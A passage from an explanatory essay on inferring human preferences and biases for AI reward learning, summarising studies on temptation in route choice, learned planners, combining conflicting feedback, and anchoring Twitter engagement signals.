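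Armstrong wrote this in 2020, when machines still had difficulty reading the psychology literature. Language models can now explain the effect of irrelevant numbers and recognise textbook cases, which gives the optimistic scenario some support. But the pessimistic scenario concerns cases where people disagree or have no ready answer, and a model trained on their writing has no better labels for those.

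Martin thought a second channel would help in both scenarios, and gave racial bias as an example of a difficult bias that differs between what people do and what they approve of. The Facebook results fit this, since the ranked feed favoured people's own race more than their stated wishes did.

### Inferring temptation from a detour

Some researchers have tried to infer both biases and preferences from actions alone. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) considered someone walking through a small town to find lunch. The short route to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop, and another branch of the doughnut chain is slightly closer to the start.

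In this model, people discount later rewards along the curve that Madden and colleagues fitted to choices about money, so they can plan to resist a temptation and then give in when it is close. A naive person doesn't foresee this change of mind, while a sophisticated person does and plans around it. The model also allows for random error and for false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open.

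A naive walker who prefers the café sets off along the short route, comes close to the doughnut shop and gives in. A sophisticated walker takes a longer route to avoid passing the shop. Someone without a bias would be unlikely to take either walk. A person who preferred the doughnut would go to the nearer branch, and a person who could resist would take the short route to the café. The clue is again a conflict, here between where the walker set out to go and where they ended up, or between their route and the shortest one.

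The algorithm calculates how probable many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and random error are, given the walk. In one test, the input was three walks by the same person, two ending at the doughnut shop and one, by the long route, at the café. The algorithm calculated a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version that didn't model temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could account for the detour only as random error.

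Evans and colleagues had no true preferences to compare with these answers, so they compared them with what human observers inferred. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. That is close to the algorithm's 59%, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so it is also compatible with an even split.

The observers' explanations depended heavily on what they already knew. In another experiment, 120 people who learned that the walker had accurate knowledge of the restaurants and had gone to the café before rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. When 71 other people saw a single walk without this background and wrote their own explanations, they suggested a false belief or a simple preference more often than temptation. The algorithm also ranked those explanations above temptation.

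The method avoids the theorem by considering only a few kinds of planner, none of which picks the worst option on purpose or ignores the rewards. The researchers also supplied the shape of the discount curve, so the algorithm can detect temptation but couldn't discover a bias they hadn't included in the model.

### Learning the bias from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to remove that restriction by training a neural network to act as the planner, predicting what the person will do from a map and a reward function. Once the network has learned how a person plans, the learner can work backwards from new behaviour to the reward function that best explains it.

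The theorem rules this out without further assumptions, so the team tried two sets of them. In one version, the learner is given the true rewards for some of the tasks, learns the planner from those, and then infers the rewards for the rest. In the other, the learner is given no true rewards, but the team assumes that the person is close to a perfect planner. The team first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour. In both versions, the team also assumed that the person plans the same way in every task.

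The tests used random 14 × 14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The 12 simulated people included naive and sophisticated discounters, a short-sighted planner, and planners who were overconfident or underconfident that their moves would work. Half also made random errors. Each learner saw behaviour from 8,000 grids. Its score was the share of the best possible reward that a perfect planner earned by following the inferred rewards.

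| What the learner assumes | Average score |
|---|---|
| The person is perfect | 67.0% |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Some rewards are known | 89.5% |
| The person is close to perfect | 86.4% |
| Only that the person always plans in the same way | 2.6% |

On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one. The last row illustrates the theorem, since nothing tied the planner to sensible behaviour and the inferred rewards were close to useless. Yet that learner best predicted what people would do on new maps. For the simulated person who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of actions correctly, compared with 64% for the learner that started from a perfect planner.

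However, a neural network only approximates planning, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. With an exact planner, a learner that assumed near-perfect behaviour scored 98% on the simulated person who behaved perfectly, while the network that learned from known rewards scored 87%. The exact planner also did better than both learned versions on all five simulated people who had a bias but made no random errors, even though its assumption about them was wrong. Most of these people still reached the best square, so a learner could find it without understanding their route. But when a person made random errors and had no other bias, the exact planner scored only 9%, compared with 91% for the network that learned from known rewards.

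In a later interview with the researcher and podcast host Daniel Filan, Shah gave a more favorable view of the Boltzmann formula than the paper did. Shah said a useful model of a human mainly has to give every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, but accepted that the formula treats consistent errors as preferences.

### Combining evidence that conflicts

A learner that can't identify the bias still has to do something with the conflict. The usual approach, which reward-rational choice and DemPref both take, is to multiply the probabilities of both kinds of evidence:

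P(θ | actions, judgements) ∝ P(θ) × P(actions | θ) × P(judgements | θ)

This rule works well when both human models are correct. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two sources settles something the other leaves uncertain, combining them leaves less uncertain than either does alone. For instance, demonstrations can settle the constant that comparisons of equal-length clips leave uncertain.

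A learner with a wrong model of the person treats the conflict as random error. Suppose the driver goes home on 27 of 100 evenings but prefers going home in 98 of 100 comparisons. A learner that uses the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 for both will pool them, count 125 choices of going home out of 200, and infer an advantage of 0.5. It will be about 95% sure that the true value is between 0.2 and 0.8. That range excludes both −1, which fits the evenings, and 4, which fits the comparisons.

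The answer depends on how much data each channel provides. With 1,000 evenings and the same 100 comparisons, going home is chosen in only 368 of 1,100 cases. The inferred advantage of going home becomes −0.7, so the car stops for a burger. Behaviour is usually easier to record than judgements are to collect, so this rule will tend to favour behaviour, whatever the person wants.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that an agent become less certain about the reward when its sources conflict. Their method starts with two reward functions, one learned from each source. It simulates a batch of behaviour, taking a random share from an agent that follows the first function and the rest from an agent that follows the second. An IRL algorithm then infers one reward function from the whole batch, as if a single agent had produced it. Repeating this with different shares gives a range of reward functions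 that produce behaviour between those of the two originals. Under the true reward, following any of these functions does at least as well as following the worse of the two originals.

A machine with such a range can act where all the candidates agree and ask about the rest. The team tested a simple version of this in a simulated kitchen, where one reward function favoured cake and the other favoured toast. Both start with dough, so the sensible plan is to make dough and stop before choosing between them. With the new method, one food overwhelmed the other less often than with simpler ways of combining the rewards, but the machine sometimes did nothing.

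The width of the range is a matter of judgement. In another test, both reward functions also gave a small reward for pasta, which uses the flour directly. The basic method still made dough, because neither original function would have led to pasta. A more cautious variant kept the flour, because it allowed for the possibility that both functions set too high a reward for the food they rewarded most. The variant is safer if both sources are wrong, but it gets less done if one of them is right. The basic method also keeps whatever the two sources agree on, including any bias they share. The researchers wrote most of the reward functions by hand, so the tests don't show how well the method handles conflicts that arise with real people.

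### Trusting one signal

Another approach is to assume that one signal is reliable and use it to interpret the others. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) did this in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, using three days of data on how millions of Twitter users responded to notifications about tweets. They treated whether a user valued a tweet as a hidden yes-or-no variable that influences everything the user does with it. They chose the "See less often" button as the reliable signal, or anchor, assuming that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. Pressing it resembles answering a survey question more than an ordinary click does, because the button's only purpose is to give feedback.

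From this anchor, the model inferred how strongly each kind of behaviour indicates value. Starting from 0.5, the probability that the user valued the tweet rose to 0.65 if they clicked on the notification, 0.84 if they followed a link in the tweet, and 0.93 if they replied.

These numbers depend heavily on the rest of the model. Users often open a tweet before deciding that they want to see fewer like it. When the researchers left this connection out of the model, a click appeared to lower the probability of value to 0.32. They noticed the problem because the result was implausible, so their own expectations about what clicks mean helped determine the answer.

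The high figure for replies is also hard to reconcile with the later finding that people on X sometimes reply to argue, though that study covered feeds rather than notifications. Milli, Belli and Hardt checked only whether the relationships in their model made sense. They suggested comparing its results with surveys about what users value, but did not report doing so.

An anchor is an unusually explicit normative assumption, in Mindermann and Armstrong's sense. Anyone who doubts the researchers' interpretation of the button can dispute it and choose another anchor.

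### Measuring both biases first

No published work appears to have carried out Martin's proposal to use the gap between one person's demonstrations and comparisons to correct for bias. Researchers could try it by building on the version of Shah and colleagues' method that uses known rewards. They could first give someone tasks with known rewards, record how the person acts and how they compare options, and measure the bias in the demonstrations and comparisons separately.

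Suppose the better option in such a task has a known advantage of 3, but the learner infers 1 from the person's actions and 2.5 from their judgements. The biases are −2 and −0.5. In a new task with unknown rewards, the learner infers −1 from actions and 0.5 from judgements, so machines using these uncorrected estimates would choose differently. Subtracting the biases gives an advantage of 1 in both cases, so the machines would agree.

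Agreement between the corrected values is a useful check. If the values still differed, either the biases would have changed between the tasks or the person's preference would depend on whether they were acting or judging. The check would not detect a change that affected both channels equally.

Finding suitable tasks is the hard part. Shah described knowing the rewards as unrealistic in practice. Filan mentioned the economists' trick of paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of the prize, so they should be worth exactly twice as much as one to somebody who weighs probabilities correctly. Games with assigned points, like the delivery game, are another option. They would reveal clumsy steering or a misunderstanding of the rules, but a player who earns points for driving past a picture of a restaurant isn't hungry, so the bias that matters on the drive home may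 never appear.
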